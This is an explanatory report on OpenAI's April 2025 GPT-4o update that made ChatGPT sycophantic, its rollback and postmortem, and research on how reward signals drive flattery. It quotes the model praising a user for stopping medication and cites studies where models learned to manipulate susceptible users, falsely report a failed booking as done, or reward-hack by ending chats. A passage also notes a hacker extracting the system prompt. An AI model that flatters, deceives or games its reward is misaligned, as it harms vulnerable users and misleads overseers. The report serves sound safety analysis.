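# OpenAI's public postmortem of the April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

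## The April 2025 update, its withdrawal and OpenAI's two explanations

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad or even delusional ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a long postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned corrections. Some observers took the disclosure as evidence of responsible incident handling, while others took it as evidence that OpenAI had checked the update poorly before releasing it.

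The update changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. According to the postmortem, OpenAI had since released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. ChatGPT offered six other models in late April 2025 (VentureBeat, 2025), but GPT-4o was the default, so a change to it reached everyone who had not chosen another model. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with the retirement set for February 13, 2026.

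### Sycophancy, training and the Model Spec

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Some researchers define it more narrowly, including the Stanford researchers quoted in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), who wrote of models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". The wider definition fits the April episode better, because some of the worst answers contained no false statements. For example, a chatbot that congratulates someone on stopping their medication serves that person badly without making a factual error. Sycophancy was also not unique to this update. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN (2025) that "all current models display some degree of sycophantic behavior".

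A model like GPT-4o first learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes how it answers users. The model learns to imitate example answers, then goes through reinforcement learning, which uses scores called reward signals to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This training changes the model itself, and the quickest way to undo it is a rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one.

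OpenAI can also steer a model without retraining it by changing the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. Users do not normally see it.

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. The version in force during the episode, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is dated April 11, two weeks before the update, and has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not change with the user's phrasing or stated opinion. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user submits a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the poem counts as a violation because it doesn't mention that the lines depart from the traditional syllable pattern.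 The document also prohibits white lies, even those told to make someone feel better.

OpenAI added that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document describes a target. The April update still fell far short of that target on a point the company had spelled out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman the day before the rollback that it was "concerning" that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from those the company intended.

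### From rollout to rollback

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's postmortem. The rest come from posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and press reports from the same days.

- Thursday, April 24 and Friday, April 25: OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday and finished it on Friday. The release note, which BGR reprinted in *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025), was one paragraph long. It promised better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". On the same Friday a user complained there that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why*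 (2025).
- Saturday, April 26 and Sunday, April 27: Complaints and screenshots spread on X and Reddit while OpenAI monitored early use. By Sunday, OpenAI wrote, it was clear that the model was not behaving as expected. Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the system prompt.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. It took around 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.
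- Tuesday, April 29: Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later in the day, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI published its first explanation that night. Within hours Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, was answering questions on Reddit.
- Friday, May 2: OpenAI published the postmortem.

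The April 25 update seems to have made a known tendency much worse. A user who wrote "lately" on the day the rollout finished was probably complaining about more than one day's use, and Altman referred on the first weekend to a couple of updates. OpenAI acknowledged in the postmortem that it had been discussing sycophancy risks in GPT-4o internally for "a while".

The Sunday night change to the system prompt led to some confusion about what had caused the sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had coaxed the model into revealing its prompt before and after the change, and the software developer Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer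 at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote". Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, although it had been natural to conclude that it was. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

The new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a company cannot simply switch it off, according to The Decoder's summary of his remarks. Jang similarly said on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt a tool to steer nuanced behavior reliably, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI therefore had to replace the model.

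### What the model told people

In the best-known example, a Reddit user asked ChatGPT for its opinion on a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. Willison (2025) quoted the reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and praised the user's instincts on production, safety and marketing. According to the title of the Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

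Another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and begun a "spiritual awakening journey". According to CNN, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on this case, Gerken reported for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

A third exchange is similar to the second and easily confused with it. Its opening message described someone who had stopped their medication and left their family, believing that relatives had made "radio signals come through the walls". ChatGPT answered "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat made clear that the message was a test written by @AISafetyMemes, an account often critical of AI companies. Although no real patient was involved, the exchange shows how the model responded to a message with plain signs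 of psychosis, which is arguably more important.

These examples are screenshots that people shared because they were striking, so they cannot establish how often the model answered in this way. Milder versions also appeared in ordinary use. Goldman, a technology reporter at *Fortune*, asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, and it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". The general pattern was never in dispute, since OpenAI itself described a model prone to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The number of such conversations in the four or five days the version was live remains unknown.

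### The two posts

The only cause OpenAI named in its first post was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies, and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company said it would refine its training and system prompts, strengthen guardrails for honesty, let more users test versions before release and widen its evaluations.

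OpenAI also treated the problem partly as a matter of taste. It wrote that with so many users, "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised a choice of personalities. That addresses complaints about tone but does little for a person whose delusions the model has endorsed, and who might well choose the agreeable personality. On harm, the company said only that sycophantic exchanges are uncomfortable and unsettling and may cause distress. It did not explain how it had tested the update or why it had gone ahead with the launch. Willison found the post "relatively thin", and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published something like this on its news site at all.

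Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller explanation. In the postmortem, it described how it trains and reviews its models and said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' ratings, so the short-term feedback discussed in the first post was now one of several possible causes. This time OpenAI also raised safety concerns, including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. It admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this had not been a primary focus. It also listed planned corrections, including a commitment to let behavior problems stop a launch.

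OpenAI disclosed only in the second post that some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behavior was "slightly off". This is the largest difference between the two explanations. The company had released the update anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it, and it wrote in the second post that this was "the wrong call".

Willison's view of OpenAI's openness improved sharply. In a May 2 entry, Willison (2025) was "delighted" with the company's new account and compared it to "a good outage postmortem". He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the launch was letting automated tests and user trials overrule its hands-on testers.

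### Why the explanations became a test of trust

Many readers of the two posts had already had doubts about OpenAI for a year. In May 2024 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. They had co-led the "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, 2024). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership "about the company's core priorities for quite some time".

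More departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that by August about 16 remained of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). The term means systems that could do most economically valuable work. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems".

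Three reports then appeared in the two weeks before the update. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as Chivers relayed in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" in that headline came from a current tester. OpenAI responded that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on nearly finished models.

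A few days later OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. It also revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, and stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), found experts divided over the revision. One outside safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to measure before deployment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed to the pattern of missing and late safety documents and concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

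The causal link between these events and the April update is weak, although Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, lists most of them under the question of how the model became so sycophantic. The researchers who left had mostly worked on controlling future systems, the complaints about shortened testing centered on dangers such as biological weapons, and GPT-4.1 was a different model. Even the persuasion tests were aimed mainly at propaganda and election interference. None of these reports identifies a person or a test whose removal allowed the flattery to reach users.

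The history is more relevant to how far to trust OpenAI's account. Kokotajlo said in City AM that there was "no law saying they have to tell the public" what their models could do. OpenAI chose to publish both posts and decided what they included, at a time when critics were already accusing it of rushing its checks and withholding its reports.

### Candor and prevention

How candid OpenAI was after the episode is a separate question from how good its checks were beforehand. A company can describe poor checks accurately, or hide a failure that careful checks missed. OpenAI's disclosure of the expert testers' warning is evidence of candor, because outsiders had no other way to learn of it, and of weak checks, because the warning did not stop the launch. It is therefore consistent to praise the postmortem and criticize the release.

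The evidence for the two questions is harder to separate. Outsiders must rely largely on OpenAI's own description of its checks to judge them, and some parts of that description are more credible than others. The company had little reason to invent a warning that it then ignored, so that admission is fairly safe to accept. Its statement that the formal tests "generally looked good" is less safe to accept because it came without scores or thresholds. Georgetown Law asked for both in July 2025, along with the name of whoever had approved the release.

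## How training pushed the model toward flattery

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several training changes that worked badly together. There is fairly good research support for the general idea that training can push a model toward flattery, but OpenAI published too little to show how much each change contributed.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

OpenAI updated GPT-4o with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These included whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. Each signal had a weight, and OpenAI wrote that the choice of signals and weights "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training".

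Besides the new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the April 25 update included better use of memory, fresher data, and other changes. OpenAI usually tested such changes separately and then combined them. It believed the combined changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

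It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. In its first post, which a user of OpenAI's forum copied into *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI mentions thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. In the postmortem, it says the update "introduced" the signal. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used ratings less directly, but OpenAI doesn't say so in either one.

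### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a new signal can reverse what training rewards. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

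- candid: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

The candid answer outscores the flattering one by 0.2 − 0.6*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes one third. At *w* = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.64 and the flattering answer 0.56, but at *w* = 0.4 the scores are 0.58 and 0.62. The candid answer's lead on the primary signal stays the same, but that signal has less weight as *w* rises.

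The example can also show how testing each change separately might miss the problem. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and OpenAI is considering two changes. One raises *w* to 0.3. The other makes flattering answers more polished, which raises their score on the primary signal from 0.5 to 0.55.

| Version | Candid total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| More weight on approval | 0.61 | 0.59 |
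| More polished flattery | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Both changes | 0.61 | 0.625 |

The candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one after either change alone, but not after both. A tester who checked only which answer scored higher would approve each change separately and be surprised by the combined result.

How much a small advantage in reward changes a model's behavior depends on how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of this training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favors reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If *β* is 25, another invented number, and the model at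 first gives the candid and the flattering answer equally often, then after training it flatters about 12% of the time at *w* = 0.2 and about 73% at *w* = 0.4.

Shapira and colleagues proved a general condition under which training increases sycophancy. When training optimizes weakly for reward, sycophancy on a prompt increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, the average no longer reliably predicts the change, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh it. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, since training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a false claim.

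They also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example at *w* = 0.4, a penalty of 0.04 on the flattering answer would cancel its reward advantage and keep the model at its original 50%. The hard part in practice is reliably detecting unwarranted agreement, since models can agree through tone or by leaving things out.

### Whether people reward agreement

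OpenAI's explanation depends on the claim that users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The best-known evidence for a similar claim predates the April 25 update by eighteen months. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied 15,000 pairs of answers for which crowdworkers had chosen the one they preferred. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But the effect was modest, since a single feature changed the chance that workers preferred an answer by about 6% at most. The workers also rewarded truthfulness.

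Developers usually train a second model to imitate people's choices between answers and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the one used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these percentages apply to unusually persuasive flattery.

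Optimizing for such scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give warmer feedback on work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same scores to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. A bias in the reward therefore doesn't determine how the finished model will behave.

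Shapira and colleagues tested the link more directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring reply from larger pools made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

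The strongest evidence about users themselves comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Their intentions to return to the chatbot, where the researchers compared them, were 13% higher after sycophantic replies. These replies also made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Users can thus rate a conversation highly even though it has left them worse off, which fits OpenAI's remark that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

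The study compared endorsement only with disapproval. It left out neutral replies, partly because people often took them as agreement. A candid but tactful answer might have done better, so the results probably overstate how much a developer would lose in ratings by making a model honest.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than usually assumed. The paper examines three datasets of human choices between answers. For each, it subtracts how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries.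 Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was not sycophantic.

Despite these averages, when users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own prompts. The April 25 update also gave some of its worst answers on personal matters. A rating signal could therefore look harmless on average and still strongly favor flattery on those topics.

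### What happens when developers train on users' reactions

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all test scenarios. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

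The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to this treatment. The model learned to recognize them from details in their background and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and these results suggest an off-the-shelf one might not have been enough.

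Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they acknowledged that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. Their experiments show what training on bad feedback can do to a model, but not how often real users give such feedback.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's assistant would give a reply a "love" reaction (a heart emoji). They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this signal, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

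| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. At the highest weight it sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn. Its tone also became more cheerful, and love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on the new signal.

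This study is the closest public counterpart to what OpenAI described. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed fixed, but both scores fell as the new signal made up a larger share of the training. OpenAI similarly said that its primary signal had lost influence. The study did not measure sycophancy, so it can't show that love reactions cause it.

A user trial that counted only love reactions would have been misleading, because it would have ranked the worst-behaved version first. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users drew on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In using thumbs ratings, they partly measured what the new signal had trained the model to produce.

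### Memory and the earlier stages of training

OpenAI was least certain about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases" but had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, thought it might be part of the cause.

Later research gives more reason for suspicion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user, while long analytical text on other subjects lowered it slightly. The users were synthetic and the experiment did not reproduce ChatGPT's memory, but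 an increase across 14 models looks like a broad effect.

Two other studies from 2026 examined how much sycophancy comes from human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training. They found that before post-training, models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained model they tested did so.

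These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because they concern where the general tendency comes from, while OpenAI was explaining a sudden increase. A signal can only hold sycophancy in check if the tendency already exists. The preference stage that Yang and colleagues studied also differs from reinforcement learning on live users' ratings. But their results make it risky to treat the thumbs signal as the whole explanation. OpenAI offered it as one example among several changes, and every update to GPT-4o involved new post-training. If the fresher data included flattering examples for the model to imitate, these could have contributed too.

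### Three outside readings

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), post-training researcher Nathan Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that it "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against". Over-optimization means raising a score until it no longer tracks what its designers care about. Lambert added that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". Flattery is plausibly the simplest way to earn reward, since the same warm tone can raise approval on almost any prompt, while a correct answer takes different knowledge each time.

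Meta's results suggest that "always" is too strong. At a weight of 0.1, the model earned more love reactions for a fairly small loss of helpfulness, and the researchers did not see the repetitive goodbyes that appeared at 0.3. Their solution was to try several weights. Lambert's reading is therefore most convincing if it means that OpenAI gave the signal too much weight or too few safeguards. He also rejected a theory he had heard from respected colleagues, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, and called the episode a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He relied partly on what people who train model behavior at AI companies had told him, so his evidence is informed but comes from insiders.

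John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024, wrote in a comment that Lambert quoted that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who believes a false claim will tend to rate a correction as a bad answer, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief and has no pride at stake.

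Shapira and colleagues conjectured the same thing but did not test it. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and the five-country dataset is consistent with the idea, but those datasets differ in many other ways, including their instructions and raters. Independent raters would not completely solve the problem. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers judging answers to other people's false beliefs still sometimes chose the sycophantic answer, more often when the misconception was hard to spot.

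Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, wanted to remove user approval from training altogether. He thought it tolerable for a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems to game that reward with answers that technically pass but do not hold up. But a model rewarded for user approval, he argued, would game the reward by exploiting users' judgment and "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". He predicted that OpenAI's approach would inevitably lead to more incidents of this kind.

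The work of Williams and colleagues supports Shear's worry, since their model learned to manipulate the people who rated it. But a full ban would also discard useful information. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer could use ratings to find faults but not to reward the model. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, objected more narrowly that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

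A ban would not remove the pressure to agree either. The crowdworkers in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analyzed also rewarded agreement, and replacing people with AI judges can recreate the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge instructed to emphasize values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge instructed to downplay those values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible risk, not a typical one.

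### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish the weights its reward signals had before and after the update, or say what the primary signal measured. In the worked example, changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to change whether the model flatters. Without the real values, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made a reckless change or narrowly misjudged a reasonable one.

OpenAI also reported no tests that removed one change at a time. Such tests would involve retraining the April 25 update without the thumbs signal, the memory change, or the fresher data in turn, and measuring sycophancy in each version. If normal behavior returned only when the thumbs signal was removed, Shear's diagnosis would look much stronger. If it returned when any one of the changes was removed, OpenAI would be right that the combination mattered. The separate tests before launch could not answer this,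 because OpenAI has reported only that each change looked beneficial, not how sycophantic each one made the model.

A large developer can afford these tests. Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days to train each version of their model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o may well be more expensive to train, but OpenAI was already retraining it regularly.

OpenAI also gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the April 25 update was than the previous version, or for how much any one change contributed. It wrote, with suitable caution, that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It called this explanation an "early assessment" and does not appear to have published a fuller one in the nineteen months since. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues still relied on OpenAI's 2025 account and described the evidence on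 this question as mostly observational.

Outside researchers can't trace how sycophancy developed during GPT-4o's training because OpenAI hasn't released the model's checkpoints or training data. Yang and colleagues could follow sycophancy from one training stage to the next in three other models because the developers had released the checkpoints and most of the training data.

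## The case that the disclosure showed responsible incident handling

OpenAI called the launch a mistake, so the case for responsible handling concerns what the company did afterward. People who make this case say that OpenAI rolled back the update within days, admitted facts that hurt it, explained a release process that AI companies rarely describe, and named specific corrections.

### Who welcomed the disclosure

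Lambert, who came closest to making the whole case, wrote two days after the postmortem that OpenAI had "handled the response very well". He predicted that people would refer to the document as one of the best summaries of how AI companies decide whether to release a newly trained model. He also gave OpenAI credit for having a Model Spec. He argued that when Google's Gemini forced diversity into its answers about history and got facts wrong, the failure would have been far more forgivable if Google had already published a goal of factual accuracy. A published goal helps outsiders tell an error from a policy, but it also makes the missing test for sycophancy harder to excuse, since OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to avoid sycophancy.

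Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first post thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem. He called the planned precautions "sensible" and was most pleased by the promise of proper release notes.

Some of OpenAI's critics also welcomed the postmortem, though they praised the company for describing its checks rather than for the checks themselves. Ryan Lowe wrote that, having criticized the company over the episode, he also wanted to say he was glad about the write-up. Steven Adler said he respected and appreciated OpenAI's plain admission that it had run no tests for sycophancy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked the company and called its information and changes "far better than nothing", but in the same commentary he judged that the release process had been close to a "five alarm fire".

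OpenAI's staff mostly explained the problem and admitted it. Altman wrote that the company had "missed the mark". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), Jang acknowledged the mistake and gave the same explanation on Reddit as the first post, and Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave that explanation on X.

Hardly anyone seems to have used the episode to defend OpenAI's safety work in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded seven AI companies on evidence gathered up to late June, ranked OpenAI second with a C. Its summary of OpenAI's strengths includes a published whistleblowing policy, a detailed model specification and regular reports of malicious use, but not the postmortem. The favorable case is therefore limited to a single document and the week leading up to it.

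### The four claims

The claim that OpenAI reversed the update quickly is the easiest to accept. Lambert estimated that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. OpenAI changed the system prompt first, which gave users some relief while the slower rollback took place. It also returned to a version whose behavior it already knew instead of rushing out a new one. OpenAI could have acted sooner, since Altman had agreed with a complaint about flattery on the day the rollout finished, but a weekend is not much time to establish that complaints about a chatbot's tone reflect a real fault.

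OpenAI admitted to more than overruling its testers and lacking a sycophancy test. It said it was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects users' attitudes back at them, but had not made this work part of its launch process. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination (a model's invention of false information) more to track progress than to stop a release. It also conceded that its review of general behavior was "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognized safety risks, and that its release notes had told users too little.

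Publishing the postmortem hurt OpenAI, because its details now supply much of the case against the company's checks. A company that only wanted to end a bad news story had reason to leave those details out.

On the release process, OpenAI described four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts, away from live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
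- In "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- A/B tests give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of users on the old one.

OpenAI publishes system cards, which report on a model's testing and known risks, for what it calls "big new launches". The April 25 update had only a one-paragraph release note. The postmortem therefore covered a kind of release that outsiders could usually learn very little about.

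How much of the disclosure was new depends on the reader. Lambert, who trains models himself, said the checks were standard practice and that he would have described the same ones without OpenAI's help. He found the hints about training more interesting. For someone with his background, the account of OpenAI's decision to launch despite the testers' unease was the rare part. Lambert guessed that OpenAI weighed on the order of hundreds of signals before a release, and thought it in some ways impressive that such failures were not more common.

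The strongest correction directly addresses that decision. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Mowshowitz, who wanted the expert testers to have a veto, thought this gave them at least a form of one. Under this rule, the unease before the April launch could have been enough to stop it. The rule does not specify how much unease is enough to block a launch, or who decides.

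### The postmortem as an engineering document

Willison's comparison with an outage postmortem can be checked more closely, because software engineers largely agree on what a postmortem should contain. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), all Google employees, write in *Postmortem Action Items* that it should cover an incident's impact, the steps taken to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. Google's *Postmortem Culture* compares a bad postmortem with a good one and explains the differences.

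OpenAI recorded the events well, dating each step from rollout to rollback. It also published promptly, three days after the incident closed. Google praises its own example of a good postmortem for coming out in less than a week.

The postmortem is also what engineers call blameless, meaning that it names no individual as the culprit. Google defends this practice by arguing that people who fear public shame may hide the facts needed to prevent the next failure. The practice conflicts with Georgetown Law's later request for the name of whoever approved the release. OpenAI could have met most of both demands by naming a role, such as the head of a particular review, and saying what information that person had.

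The postmortem is weakest on impact. OpenAI described the kinds of harm sycophancy can do but gave no figures for how many people had used the update or how often it had flattered them. Google asks for numbers, or "a well-informed estimate" where firm data do not exist, arguing that a team can't know it has fixed a problem unless it can measure it.

In explaining the sycophancy, OpenAI named several training changes but did not establish how much each contributed. It explained much better why its review failed, identifying a missing test, a warning and a decision to go ahead with the release.

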